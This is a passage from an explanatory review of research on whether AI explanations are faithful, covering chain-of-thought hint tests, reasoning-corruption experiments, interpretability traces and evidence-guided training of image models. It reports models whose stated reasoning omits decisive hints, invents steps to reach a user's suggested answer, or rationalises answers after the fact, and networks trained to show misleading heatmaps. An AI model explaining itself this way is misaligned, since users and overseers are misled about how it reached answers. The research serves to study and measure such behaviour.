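GPT-6 Astra pointed out each of these mismatches in about three minutes when the researchers asked it to compare the paper with the code. Confirming them took careful work by hand. The researchers do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code proves the theorem. The paper's stronger lemma may well be true, but the Lean code does not prove it.

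They also prove that no computer program could resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. The task is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, known as the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve in general. A perfect translator for all possible texts is therefore impossible, but people can still check a particular paper against a particular formal proof, as the researchers did for two of the paper's estimates.

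The mismatches don't affect the theorem, but they matter to mathematicians who want to learn from the written argument or reuse one of its lemmas. Those readers have to check the lemma themselves or use the weaker version that Lean has verified.

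## Testing whether a stated explanation reflects the model's own process

A written solution can be correct at every step and still not reflect how the model reached its answer. Grading can't reveal this, so researchers test whether an explanation is faithful in three ways. They change the question and check whether the explanation mentions the change that affected the answer, edit the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes, or trace the computation inside the network.

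The concern that a stated explanation may not reflect a model's own process predates chains of thought. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) studied versions of T5, a Google language model, that wrote an answer and a rationale together. A large network could learn to do both well without connecting them. The paper therefore tested whether noise harmed the answer and the rationale to a similar extent, and whether both depended on the same words in the question. T5 did well on both tests, but an unfaithful rationale could also pass them.

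### Hints that the explanation leaves out

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) gave models worked examples that favoured a particular answer. The models followed the bias, but their chains of thought gave other reasons and did not mention the examples. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton et al., 2025) applied the idea to reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering.

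*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a typical version of the test. A model answers a multiple-choice question. The researchers then ask the question again with a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", where B is chosen at random from the options the model did not pick. If the model switches to B, a second language model judges whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. A keyword search would be unreliable because a model can mention the professor while checking an answer it reached independently.

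In *Lie to Me* (2026), hints influenced 10,276 answers from 12 reasoning models, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of them (69.7%). The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A different judging procedure raised GPT-OSS-120B's rate from 84.9% to 94.7% and lowered OLMo-3.1-32B-Think's from 81.0% to 71.9%, so small differences between models mean little.

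A hint that names a random option is usually wrong. If a model gets 80% of four-option questions right, a hint naming at random one of the three options it didn't choose is right about 7% of the time (20% × 1/3). Such tests show that an explanation can omit a decisive influence, but they don't show how often this happens when the answer is right.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* also argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to reconsider option B, and it then finds a good argument for B that settles the question. A chain of thought containing only that argument is incomplete, but what it describes did happen. If the model would have accepted any argument for B, however bad, the same chain of thought would be misleading, so omitting the hint doesn't by itself show whether the explanation is faithful.

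*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tests models without planting hints. The researchers asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models systematically answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a coherent argument each time. If X and Y differ in size, one of the two answers is right, and the argument for it may contain no error. But the model probably gave that answer because of a general tendency towards yes or no, for which the researchers present preliminary evidence.

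The rate of such contradictions was as high as 13% for some commercial models, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking. These low rates are encouraging, but they don't show that the remaining explanations are faithful, because a model that recalls the answer and then composes an argument for it would never contradict itself.

### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

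If a model's written steps produce its answer, changing the steps should change the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 chains of thought for each question, most of them three to six sentences long. In one test, they cut the text off after a given sentence and asked the model for an answer. In another, they replaced one sentence with a false version and let the model continue from there.

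One question asks what share of a fictional people own at least four televisions, if 30% own at least one and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied 0.3 by 0.24 and chose the correct answer, 7.2%. Lanham and colleagues then changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning, and this error changed its answer. It calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. The researchers describe this as choosing the nearest option, but 7.2% is slightly nearer to 6%.

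The table shows roughly how often each change altered the answer, averaged over the places where the researchers cut or corrupted the text.

| Questions | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
| Exam subjects (MMLU) | 12% | 21% | 68% | 71% |
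| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 12% | 23% | 71% | 66% |
| Harder school science (ARC Challenge) | 5% | 11% | 88% | 90% |
| Easier school science (ARC Easy) | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

The model depended most on its written reasoning on the questions that were hardest for it. On the easier science questions, it was 96% accurate with or without reasoning, so it hardly needed the steps it wrote. On logic questions, the reasoning changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one percentage point, so it introduced almost as many errors as it corrected.

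An explanation may be true even if the answer stays the same. The model may have gone through the same steps internally before writing them down, or it may have noticed the inserted mistake and corrected it. An answer can also depend on written steps that leave out something else that influenced it, such as a hint. Lanham and colleagues therefore regard each test as ruling out one way of being unfaithful.

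Two tests ruled out other explanations for why written reasoning improved this model's accuracy. Replacing the reasoning with a string of dots gave no improvement over answering immediately, so the benefit did not come merely from having more text to process. When another model reworded the reasoning without seeing the question, accuracy barely changed, so the benefit did not come from information hidden in the exact wording.

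Model size also mattered. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter version changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues suggest that people who need faithful reasoning may sometimes have to choose a less capable model. Their suggestion is based on models that predate today's reasoning models and on how much the answer depends on the reasoning text, which is only one part of faithfulness.

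*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) combines this kind of editing with measurements of the network's internal state. Its experiments use only cases where the final answer is correct, so that a model's failure at the task isn't mistaken for unfaithful reasoning. The researchers corrupt one step, delete everything after it, and look for the point in the chain where a step most influences the answer.

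### Image models that follow misleading text

Vision-language models could in principle check their reasoning against the picture. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested five open models in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*. Other teams had built these models from Qwen2.5-VL-7B using reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn a reward. The questions covered simple skills such as counting and judging where objects are.

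The researchers first suppressed the written reasoning. Accuracy rose in 12 of the 25 combinations of model and benchmark, fell in 12 and stayed the same in one. It changed by less than 2.3 points in all but two cases, both improvements. This suggests that accuracy on these questions usually did not depend on the written reasoning.

Misleading text still lowered the models' accuracy substantially, whether it was a caption asserting a wrong answer or a false statement at the start of the chain of thought. After the false statement, two of the models gave the correct option a probability close to zero. Adding "but I think" after the statement recovered much of the loss, so the models could still find the answer in the picture.

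Some models kept answering correctly when their reasoning began with a false statement, but many of those correct answers came with reasoning that concluded the opposite. The models that best resisted misleading text were also the most inconsistent, even on unaltered questions. Presumably their answers came from the picture, while their written reasoning continued from the false statement.

A contradiction of this kind is strong evidence that the answer did not follow from the text. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer did follow from it, since a model can write a matching argument for an answer it already has. Zhao and colleagues use "faithful" to mean only that the reasoning and answer agree, and they distinguish this from whether the reasoning describes the model's internal process.

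The researchers also trained their own model, giving a reward of 1 for a right answer in the required format and 0.1 for the format alone. Accuracy rose with training, but the reasoning and the answer increasingly disagreed, which is unsurprising because the reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning. Adding a reward for agreement reduced the disagreement. Combining that reward with misleading training examples, however, made training unstable and put the model at risk of learning shortcuts.

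Four closed models from OpenAI and Google lost less accuracy than the open models and were much more consistent. They still made some odd concessions to the text, such as reinterpreting a cooler as a "bucket" to fit a false caption. The comparison is imperfect for the false-start test, because the researchers could insert text directly into the open models' reasoning but could only instruct the closed models to begin with it.

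### Two ways to add 36 and 59

Tests that change the text examine only the network's inputs and outputs. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built a replacement for parts of the network from 30 million "features", units that often correspond to a recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they traced which features activated which others, then suppressed some of them in the original model to see whether its behaviour changed as predicted.

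They asked the model for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it described the method that schools teach:

1. Add the ones: 6 + 9 = 15. Write 5 and carry 1.
2. Add the tens: 3 + 5 + 1 = 9.
3. The answer is 95.

The trace showed two routes running in parallel:

1. One route estimated the size of the answer. Features for "something near 36" plus "something near 60" activated a feature for "the sum is near 92".
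2. The other found the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated one for a sum ending in 5, much as a person recalls a memorised table.
3. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The labels are rough summaries of what each feature responds to, which is why 36 and 60 can lead to 92. The trace contained no sign of carrying a 1.

The answer is right and the stated method is valid, so a grader would find nothing wrong. But the stated and internal methods can fail differently. Carrying always works if each step is right, whereas the internal method needs an estimate within 5 of the true sum. An estimate of 89 would make 85 the nearest candidate instead of 95, so the answer would be wrong by 10. A user who believed the stated explanation would have no reason to expect such an error.

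Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain by imitating text that people wrote, but it developed its method of adding during training without such text to copy. The explanation in this example came after the answer, so it doesn't show that a chain of thought written beforehand is equally disconnected from how the model reaches its answer.

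The researchers examined chains of thought separately. In one problem that required the square root of 0.64, the trace showed the model using the square root of 64, as its written steps implied. In another, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and continue from there, and the user claimed to have worked out a final answer of 4. The model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and reported a cosine of 0.8. The true value, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755.

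Changing the user's suggested answer confirmed the difference. In the cosine problem, the written reasoning ended at whatever answer the user suggested. In the square-root problem, the model still computed the root of 64 as 8 and reached the right result. The same model can therefore write faithful reasoning when it can do a calculation and invent steps when it can't.

These examples are selected successes. The method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even then it captured only a small part of the model's computation. It can show that a particular explanation is unfaithful, but it can't yet measure how often explanations are unfaithful.

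### Explanations that help predict the model

Hint tests also become less useful as models improve, because a model that rarely falls for hints produces few influenced answers to examine. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether explanations help an observer predict how the model will behave on similar inputs, as faithful explanations should.

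They used seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. A model receives, for example, a patient's details, predicts whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, sees all this except the explanation and guesses what the first model will answer for a similar patient, whose details differ in at most two respects. It then guesses again with the explanation. The measure, called normalised simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

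gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or 33%. A gain of zero means the explanations didn't help, and a negative gain means they misled the predictor.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases with five predictors. Explanations helped the predictors for every model, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. The conclusion held when the predictors saw the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for users. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, even a perfect predictor could have reached a gain of only 77.8%, compared with 35.6% with the explanations.

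Any sensible explanation might provide part of the benefit, whoever wrote it. A control experiment therefore substituted explanations by models from other families that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This is evidence that models have some information about themselves that other models lack. The advantage is small, though, because the other models' explanations produced 88 to 95% of the gain.

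An explanation can help an observer predict a model's behaviour without being complete. Suppose a model uses chest pain and age to predict heart disease, but its explanation includes only chest pain. An observer can still anticipate how the prediction changes when chest pain is absent, and will be wrong mainly about patients who differ in age. An explanation can even help predict behaviour without describing the model's process. Someone who believed that Claude 3.5 Haiku carries the 1 would expect it to answer 96 for 37 + 59, and would usually be right about such sums.

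The gain also doesn't measure whether the model's reasons are good. A model that diagnosed heart disease from age alone, and gave age as its reason, would score very well. This makes the measure useful for finding bad reasons, provided the explanation reveals them.

About 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer, so a good average gain is weak evidence that an individual explanation is reliable. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, saying it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve despite that principle. The average gain was lowest on these moral dilemmas, at 6.0%, and highest on diabetes predictions, at 42.8%.

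### Whether the text counts as reasoning

Researchers disagree about what a chain of thought is. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026) describes several of their views. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University compares the text to the mumbling of someone trying to jog their memory. He hypothesizes that a model retrieves an approximate answer from what it learned in training, and that the text, whether or not it describes valid steps, makes the right answer easier to retrieve.

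His group found that replacing a model's correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text did not harm its performance on a formal reasoning task. Even a model trained only on correct reasoning sometimes wrote invalid steps before a correct solution. Weiyan Shi and colleagues reported that 30 to 60% of the steps in open reasoning models barely affected their answers to mathematics questions.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says that the company's model reasons as a human would. He attributes well-known negative results from Apple to a training quirk in now-obsolete models, and says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute accepts that writing out steps improves answers, but says that the text isn't necessarily faithful and that much of it can be removed. Pavel Izmailov of New York University and Anthropic doubts that reinforcement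 learning gives models an incentive to write faithful reasoning.

Bubeck and Kambhampati are partly talking about different things. Kambhampati does not deny that the models solve hard problems, and their solutions don't show whether the accompanying text is faithful. But the claim that the words hardly matter is too strong as a general rule. In the experiments by Lanham and colleagues, paraphrasing the text preserved accuracy but replacing it with dots did not, so the model was using the text's meaning. William Merrill and colleagues did get strings of dots to work in 2024. The two findings are compatible if a model has to learn to use dots. Lanham and colleagues say such strings may have been unlike anything in their model's training data.

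The disagreement may matter little in practice when people can check the result independently. Mitchell makes this point with AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures, but she still wants models to be right for the right reasons, so that people can trust them where checking is harder.

Outsiders have limited means of testing whether the strongest models' explanations reflect how they reached their answers. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all keep their models' original chains of thought private, so independent researchers can't cut or corrupt the text to see whether the answer changes. When Bubeck was asked whether OpenAI's solution to the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, had relied on outside tools, he replied that anyone could read the chain of thought. But OpenAI had published only a summary, which two human experts rewrote with the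 help of another model.

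## Training image models to rely on the right evidence

Training on labels alone lets an image model rely on any cue that predicts them. Several research groups have therefore added a second training goal that depends on the model's evidence. Some use hand-drawn masks, and others use lists of features written by a language model. Most of these methods act on a heatmap, so they could improve the heatmap without making the model rely on better evidence.

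### Penalising reliance on the wrong pixels

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017), ask an expert to mark the parts of a training image that should not matter. Training then penalises the network if small changes to those parts would change its output. For a single image, the loss is:

loss = −log p + λ₁ × Σ (Aⱼ × Gⱼ)² + λ₂ × Σ θᵢ²

- **Right answers.** p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so the first term is the usual cross-entropy loss.
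- **Right reasons.** Aⱼ is 1 if the expert marked pixel j as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. Gⱼ is the input gradient, which measures how quickly the sum of the log probabilities of all the classes changes as pixel j changes. Unmarked pixels add nothing to this term.
- **Small weights.** The θᵢ are the network's weights, and the last term discourages large ones.

The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count.

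For example, a model might have two inputs, where x₁ is a real sign of class A and x₂ is a decoy that the expert has marked. The model computes a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and converts it into a probability q for class A with the standard logistic function. The penalised gradient is then w₂ × (1 − 2q). If q stays at 0.9, reducing w₂ from 2 to 1 changes the gradient from −1.6 to −0.8 and cuts its square from 2.56 to 0.64. Giving every image a probability of one half would also remove the penalty, but the first term would then be large. The best option is to shrink w₂ and rely on x₁.

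Ross and colleagues penalise gradients on irrelevant pixels instead of rewarding gradients on relevant ones because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant pixel's gradient should be. It can rightly be small when the network is confident.

The researchers tested the method on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, after adding a small grey square to a random corner of each picture. In the training pictures, the square's brightness was 255 − 25 × the digit, so a zero had a white square and a nine had a nearly black one. In the test pictures, the brightness was random. A network that scored 96% on ordinary test digits scored only 55% on these test pictures, despite getting 99.6% of its training pictures right. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant during training, accuracy on the test pictures returned to the ordinary level. This shows, without a heatmap, that the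 network had stopped relying on the squares, because otherwise it would have kept making mistakes.

An engineer can't choose λ₁ by checking accuracy on held-out images, since those usually contain the same misleading cue. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal in size. In their tests, an error of a factor of ten made little difference, but a far larger value reduced the network's accuracy to chance.

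The method may need few annotations. In another test, either of two rules was enough to classify tiny coloured pictures, and the network always learned the one about the corners. Marking the corners in about 1,000 pictures, or 5% of the data, made it learn the other rule. Fifty marked pictures were enough if every training batch included some of them.

If nobody knows which cue is misleading, the researchers suggest training a network, marking the pixels it was most sensitive to as irrelevant, and training another. On the digits with grey squares, the second network matched ordinary accuracy even though nobody had marked the squares. Some later networks in the sequence went back to using the squares. The procedure yields several accurate models that rely on different cues, and an expert still has to choose among them.

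A small gradient doesn't prove that a network ignores a pixel. Suppose part of a network switches on only when the grey square is darker than some threshold. A tiny change in brightness that doesn't cross the threshold has no effect, so the gradient is zero, but a change large enough to cross it can alter the answer.

### Small datasets

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, found that the gradient penalty rarely beat ordinary training when images were scarce. They used drawings of foxes and cats, which differ in head shape, and triangles that point up or down. In each picture, they marked a small area containing the feature that decides the label.

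The researchers tested whether the networks had learned that feature by showing them pictures with most of the rest removed. They reduced foxes and cats to a triangle or a circle, and cut a vertical slice from the middle of each large triangle. The table gives the average accuracy on these reduced pictures for 30 networks trained on equal numbers of pictures from each class.

| Training pictures | Labels only | Gradient penalty | Tao and Shokri's method |
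|---|---|---|---|
| 50 foxes and cats | 58.7% | 61.6% | 77.2% |
| 1,000 foxes and cats | 84.6% | 82.2% | 91.6% |
| 50 triangles | 71.3% | 59.6% | 83.3% |
| 100 triangles | 67.3% | 60.5% | 85.5% |

Tao and Shokri attribute the penalty's poor results to heatmaps being an unreliable guide to what a network uses, and to the two parts of the loss sometimes pushing the same weights in opposite directions. Their own method uses no heatmaps and alternates between two stages. The first trains the whole network on the labels. The second blanks out everything except the marked area and records the features that the network's early layers compute from what remains. It then adjusts a single added layer so that the features of the full picture resemble those of the blanked-out one.

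The advantage did not hold in every test. With 1,000 images of foxes and cats in a ratio of nine to one, all three methods scored between 82% and 84%.

These results are compatible with the ones on handwritten digits, which had many pictures and one strong cue that the researchers knew to be misleading. Tao and Shokri argue that anyone who knows of such a cue should remove it from the data. Removal works for a grey square in a corner but is harder when the cue overlaps the object or the mask is only approximate. A penalty works better with rough masks because it leaves the pixels in place.

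### Matching human annotations

The neural harmonizer, which Fel and colleagues introduced in their study of 84 ImageNet networks, trains a network to match human judgements of which parts of an image are important. In addition to the usual loss on the labels, it penalises differences between the network's gradient heatmap and a map from the ClickMe game at several resolutions. The coarser comparisons are useful because players reveal whole patches, whereas gradients vary from pixel to pixel.

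Harmonization brought networks closer to the human maps without reducing accuracy. The closer match is weak evidence of better reasons, since the training directly rewarded agreement with such maps. Because accuracy did not fall, the result at least shows that the networks did not need their less human-like heatmaps to be accurate.

The most serious challenge to this kind of training came from research on visual question answering, in which a model answers a written question about a picture. Models can often guess the answer from the question alone, for example that a banana is yellow. Several teams had improved accuracy by training models to give importance to image regions that people had marked. In 2020, Shrestha and colleagues repeated this with random regions and found that accuracy still improved. They concluded that the term added to the training objective reduced overfitting in general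 and did not teach the models to use more relevant regions.

Ying and colleagues designed VisFIS partly in response. The model receives a picture as a set of detected objects, and annotations give the importance of each object to the question. VisFIS adds four goals to the usual loss:

- **Sufficiency.** The model should answer correctly when it receives only the important objects.
- **Uncertainty.** It should give every answer the same probability when it receives only unimportant objects.
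- **Invariance.** Unimportant objects should have an importance score of zero.
- **Alignment.** The model's importance scores should resemble the annotated ones.

The researchers tested the models on question types that were rare in training, using three collections. CLEVR-XAI has computer-drawn scenes, while GQA and VQA-HAT have real photographs. People made VQA-HAT's annotations by uncovering the parts of a blurred picture that they needed to answer each question. The annotations for the other two collections come from the data used to generate the questions.

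| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| Labels, with random objects hidden | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| VisFIS | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS with random annotations | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

VisFIS did worse than ordinary training when the annotations were random. Ying and colleagues take this as proof that the improvement comes from the content of the annotations. Hiding random objects (second row) is a fairer comparison, because it adds no false information, whereas random annotations train the model to ignore objects it needs. Hiding random objects provided about a third of the gain on CLEVR-XAI, so Shrestha and colleagues were partly right about this kind of training, but the correct annotations added another 4.7 points.

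Five earlier methods mostly failed to beat ordinary training in the same tests, which supports the original criticism. VisFIS helped less with a stronger model, LXMERT, raising its accuracy on the shifted CLEVR-XAI questions from 73.8% to 74.8%.

The heatmaps did not improve along with accuracy. On CLEVR-XAI, agreement between the model's importance scores and the annotations fell from 28.8 out of 100 with ordinary training to 22.7 with VisFIS. Training with the alignment goal alone gave the highest agreement, 37.2, but accuracy on the shifted questions was 41.6%, about two points below the full method.

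### Replacing masks with lists of features

Drawing masks for every feature in a million photographs is too expensive. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2024), Li, Ma and Peng try to do without them. They begin with the problem they would like to solve, in which every reason has a known location:

minimise the average of ℓ(f(x), y), subject to g(x, r; f) = V(x, r) for every rationale r of category y

Here ℓ is the loss on the label, and a rationale is a visible feature such as "pointed beak". The function g gives the model's heatmap for that feature in image x, and V gives the region where the feature really is. Neither the list of rationales nor V is available at the start.

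GPT-4's concepts for each ImageNet category form a small tree, with the category at the top, its main parts below it, and the details of each part at the bottom. A wombat, for example, has a stocky body and a bare nose. To keep the format consistent, the researchers put several finished trees in the prompt.

Four people, mostly graduate students, rated three samples of 50 categories. Their average scores were 4.85 out of 5 for factual accuracy, 4.66 for completeness and 4.54 for whether the features are visually distinct. GPT-4o and GPT-4V gave similar scores, so the researchers used automatic ratings for the whole collection. In those ratings, 964 categories scored at least 4. Models from the same family as the model that wrote the collection may share its mistakes, though their agreement with the human raters makes this less of a concern.

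Li, Ma and Peng make a heatmap of how much each patch of a picture contributes to CLIP's output. CLIP's image part divides the picture into patches and passes them through many layers. Its final list of numbers for the picture is a sum, so they can calculate how much each patch contributed in each layer. They give more weight to the layers that matter most. To set a layer's weight, they measure how far accuracy drops when they replace the layer's contribution with its average over many images, then divide that drop by the total for all layers.

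If two layers cause drops of 5 and 15 points, their weights are 0.25 and 0.75. If a patch's contributions in those layers match the text "pointed beak" with strengths of 0.4 and 0.8, its heat for that text is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.7.

The paper calls this heatmap faithful because it outlines objects more accurately than six other methods. Its average intersection over union with human outlines was 58.0%, versus 54.5% for the next best method. But agreement with human outlines measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. The weighting also makes the heatmap less exact in one respect, because the unweighted contributions add up to the model's output and the weighted ones do not.

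**Two substitutes for the masks.** For each feature, the method keeps only the patches whose heat exceeds a threshold and adds up their contributions. The result, h(r), represents the evidence for that feature. Training then imposes two conditions:

- **Separation.** The evidence for different features of the same category must differ by at least some amount.
- **Reconstruction.** The evidence for all the features together must be close to the text for the category.

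Turning these conditions into penalties gives the loss:

loss = label loss − λ × D(h(r), h(r′)) + γ × D(Σ h(r), t(y))

D is a distance, r and r′ are two features of the same category, and t(y) is the list of numbers that CLIP produces for the category's name. The paper prints a plus sign before λ, but with a positive λ that would pull the features together and contradict the separation condition, so the formula here uses a minus sign instead.

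Reconstruction is meant to stop the model from separating "beak" and "tail" by assigning each to an arbitrary piece of sky. But neither separation nor reconstruction determines which feature goes where. If the evidence for "beak" and "tail" were swapped, the distance between them and their sum would stay the same. The method therefore depends on CLIP already being able to recognize a beak to some degree, and only a comparison with real outlines can show whether the features are in the right places.

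### What the gains are measured against

Li, Ma and Peng trained a small version of CLIP on ImageNet for eight rounds, then tested it on nine other image collections without further training. They also measured how well the heatmaps for bird parts matched human outlines, and how little the heatmaps for different features overlapped.

| Model | Accuracy on nine collections | Match with outlines of bird parts | Separation of features |
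|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 70.5% | 14.4% | 0.420 |
| CLIP fine-tuned on the same images and text | 63.0% | 12.1% | 0.374 |
| Li, Ma and Peng's method | 73.1% | 21.9% | 0.785 |

The reported accuracy gain of 10.1 points is relative to the fine-tuned model, which had become worse than the original CLIP at recognising things outside ImageNet. This comparison fairly measures what the two conditions add, because both models learned from the same images and text. The accuracy gain over the original CLIP is 2.6 points. The gains of 7.5 points in localisation and 36.5 points in separation are also relative to the original CLIP.

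Localisation improved for every bird part but remained poor. The match rose from 16.6% to 25.3% for heads and from 3.1% to 10.1% for beaks. On a broader collection of object parts, it rose from 5.2% to 11.2%.

Both conditions seem necessary. With the full method, the match with bird parts was 21.9% and accuracy on bird species was 56.0%. Without separation, these figures fell to 11.5% and 43.3%. Without reconstruction, they fell to 8.6% and 25.8%, so training the heatmaps towards separation alone can evidently do a lot of harm.

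### When the heatmap is also the training target

When training rewards a model for its heatmaps, better heatmaps are weaker evidence that the model has better reasons for its outputs. The large gain in separation is close to what the loss was designed to produce, so it mainly shows that the optimisation worked. The gain in localisation is stronger evidence, because training did not use the outlines of bird parts. Even so, the training signal and the test score both relied on the same method of computing heatmaps.

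In 2019, Heo, Joo and Moon trained networks to produce misleading heatmaps while keeping almost all of their accuracy. Nothing suggests that Li, Ma and Peng's model learned to do the same, but the 2019 result shows that a heatmap and the process behind it don't have to improve together.

Testing the model on edited pictures avoids the problem. For a bird classifier, an engineer could paint over the beak and check whether the model's score for "pointed beak" falls more than it does after a similar edit elsewhere on the bird.

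### Rationales in words and stable heatmaps

Mao and colleagues used their collections of pictures with matching rationales to train a "why prompt", a short series of adjustable vectors that they add to the input of the part of CLIP that processes images. The rest of the model stays unchanged. Training adjusts the vectors so that CLIP places each picture closer to the sentence with its own category and rationale, and further from other sentences. They trained on 80% of the pictures and tested on the rest.

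| Collection | Label and rationale right, before | After | Label right, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10+ | 42.57% | 70.82% | 87.09% | 89.07% |
| CIFAR-100+ | 6.43% | 22.27% | 70.14% | 66.88% |
| Food101+ | 5.73% | 25.25% | 75.80% | 77.08% |
| Caltech101+ | 5.99% | 23.64% | 72.54% | 76.07% |
| SUN+ (scenes) | 0.94% | 6.70% | 25.21% | 14.99% |

The prompt increased the share of doubly right answers on all five collections. On SUN+, however, it reduced the number of correct labels by about two fifths. Prediction trustworthiness, the share of right answers with right reasons, rose there from 4% to 45%, but this measure doesn't reflect the drop in accuracy.

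The test pictures have the same categories and rationales as the training pictures, so the model could have improved by memorising which rationales belong to which category. Results on new collections make this explanation less likely. A prompt trained on scenes raised the share of doubly right answers on food from 5.73% to 8.94%, although it was not trained on the food categories. It also reduced label accuracy from 75.80% to 60.84%.

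In *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023) try to keep a model's evidence stable when conditions change, without needing masks or rationales. One of their datasets, Terra Incognita, contains wildlife photographs from automatic cameras at four locations. They trained on some locations and tested on another. With ordinary training, the change of location lowered explanation fidelity, a measure of heatmap quality, from 0.778 to 0.584. Even when the model named the animal correctly, its heatmap sometimes highlighted tree branches.

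Their method takes two photographs of the same kind of animal from different locations and blends them, for example 90% of one and 10% of the other. It penalises any difference between the heatmap of the blended photograph and the same blend of the two original photographs' heatmaps. An even heatmap would satisfy this condition trivially, so a second penalty keeps the total heat low.

The method raised average accuracy from 46.1% to 53.0% at unfamiliar locations and from 77.5% to 79.5% on VLCS, which combines four photograph collections. It also reduced prediction error on a table of urban land data by 18.5%.

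These gains are useful, but stable evidence can still be wrong. A linear model's gradient heatmap is the same for every image, so it satisfies the blending condition whatever the model relies on. If every training camera printed a timestamp that helped to predict the animal, a model could consistently rely on the timestamp. The method can discourage cues that vary between the training locations, but it can't detect a bad cue that all the locations share.

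### Models that predict through named concepts

Engineers can build the explanation into the model instead of adjusting a heatmap. In a concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues described in 2020, one network takes the image and estimates values for a list of named concepts. A second, usually simpler, model predicts the label from those values alone. For a knee X-ray, the concepts might include bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and the label might be the severity of arthritis. If the first network wrongly detects a bone spur, a doctor who notices the error can correct that value and get a new prediction.

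The second model certainly used the concept values, but that doesn't make them correct reasons, because the first model can still estimate "bone spur" from a hospital marker. The concept values can also carry information that their names don't suggest, a problem researchers call leakage.

Suppose a classifier tells horses from donkeys with a single concept, "wearing a saddle", and saddles are equally common on both animals. The concept should be useless. But the first network reports a probability, and its values might look like this:

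| | Saddle | No saddle |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| Donkey | 0.89 | 0.09 |

A user who rounds these numbers sees what looks like a perfect saddle detector. The second model can identify the animal from the last digit and get every label right. An explanation such as "horse, because it is wearing a saddle" would then be false, and correcting the saddle value by hand would have unpredictable effects.

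Training both parts together can easily cause leakage, because the loss on the label falls when the first network passes on any information that helps predict the label. Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that leakage can also happen when the first network is trained only to predict the concepts. In one of their tests, a model predicted whether handwritten digits were odd or even from concepts that should have been irrelevant to those digits, and still did much better than chance.

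The obvious remedy is to pass only a "yes" or "no" for each concept to the second model. In the example, the second model can then only guess, which is the right outcome for a useless concept. But accuracy falls whenever the list of concepts is incomplete, and rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty. In 2022, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez proposed keeping the yes-or-no values but predicting the concepts in sequence, so that each can depend on the earlier ones. They also added a separate channel for information that the named concepts miss. This keeps other information out of the concepts, but users have to accept that part of each decision rests on information that no named concept describes.

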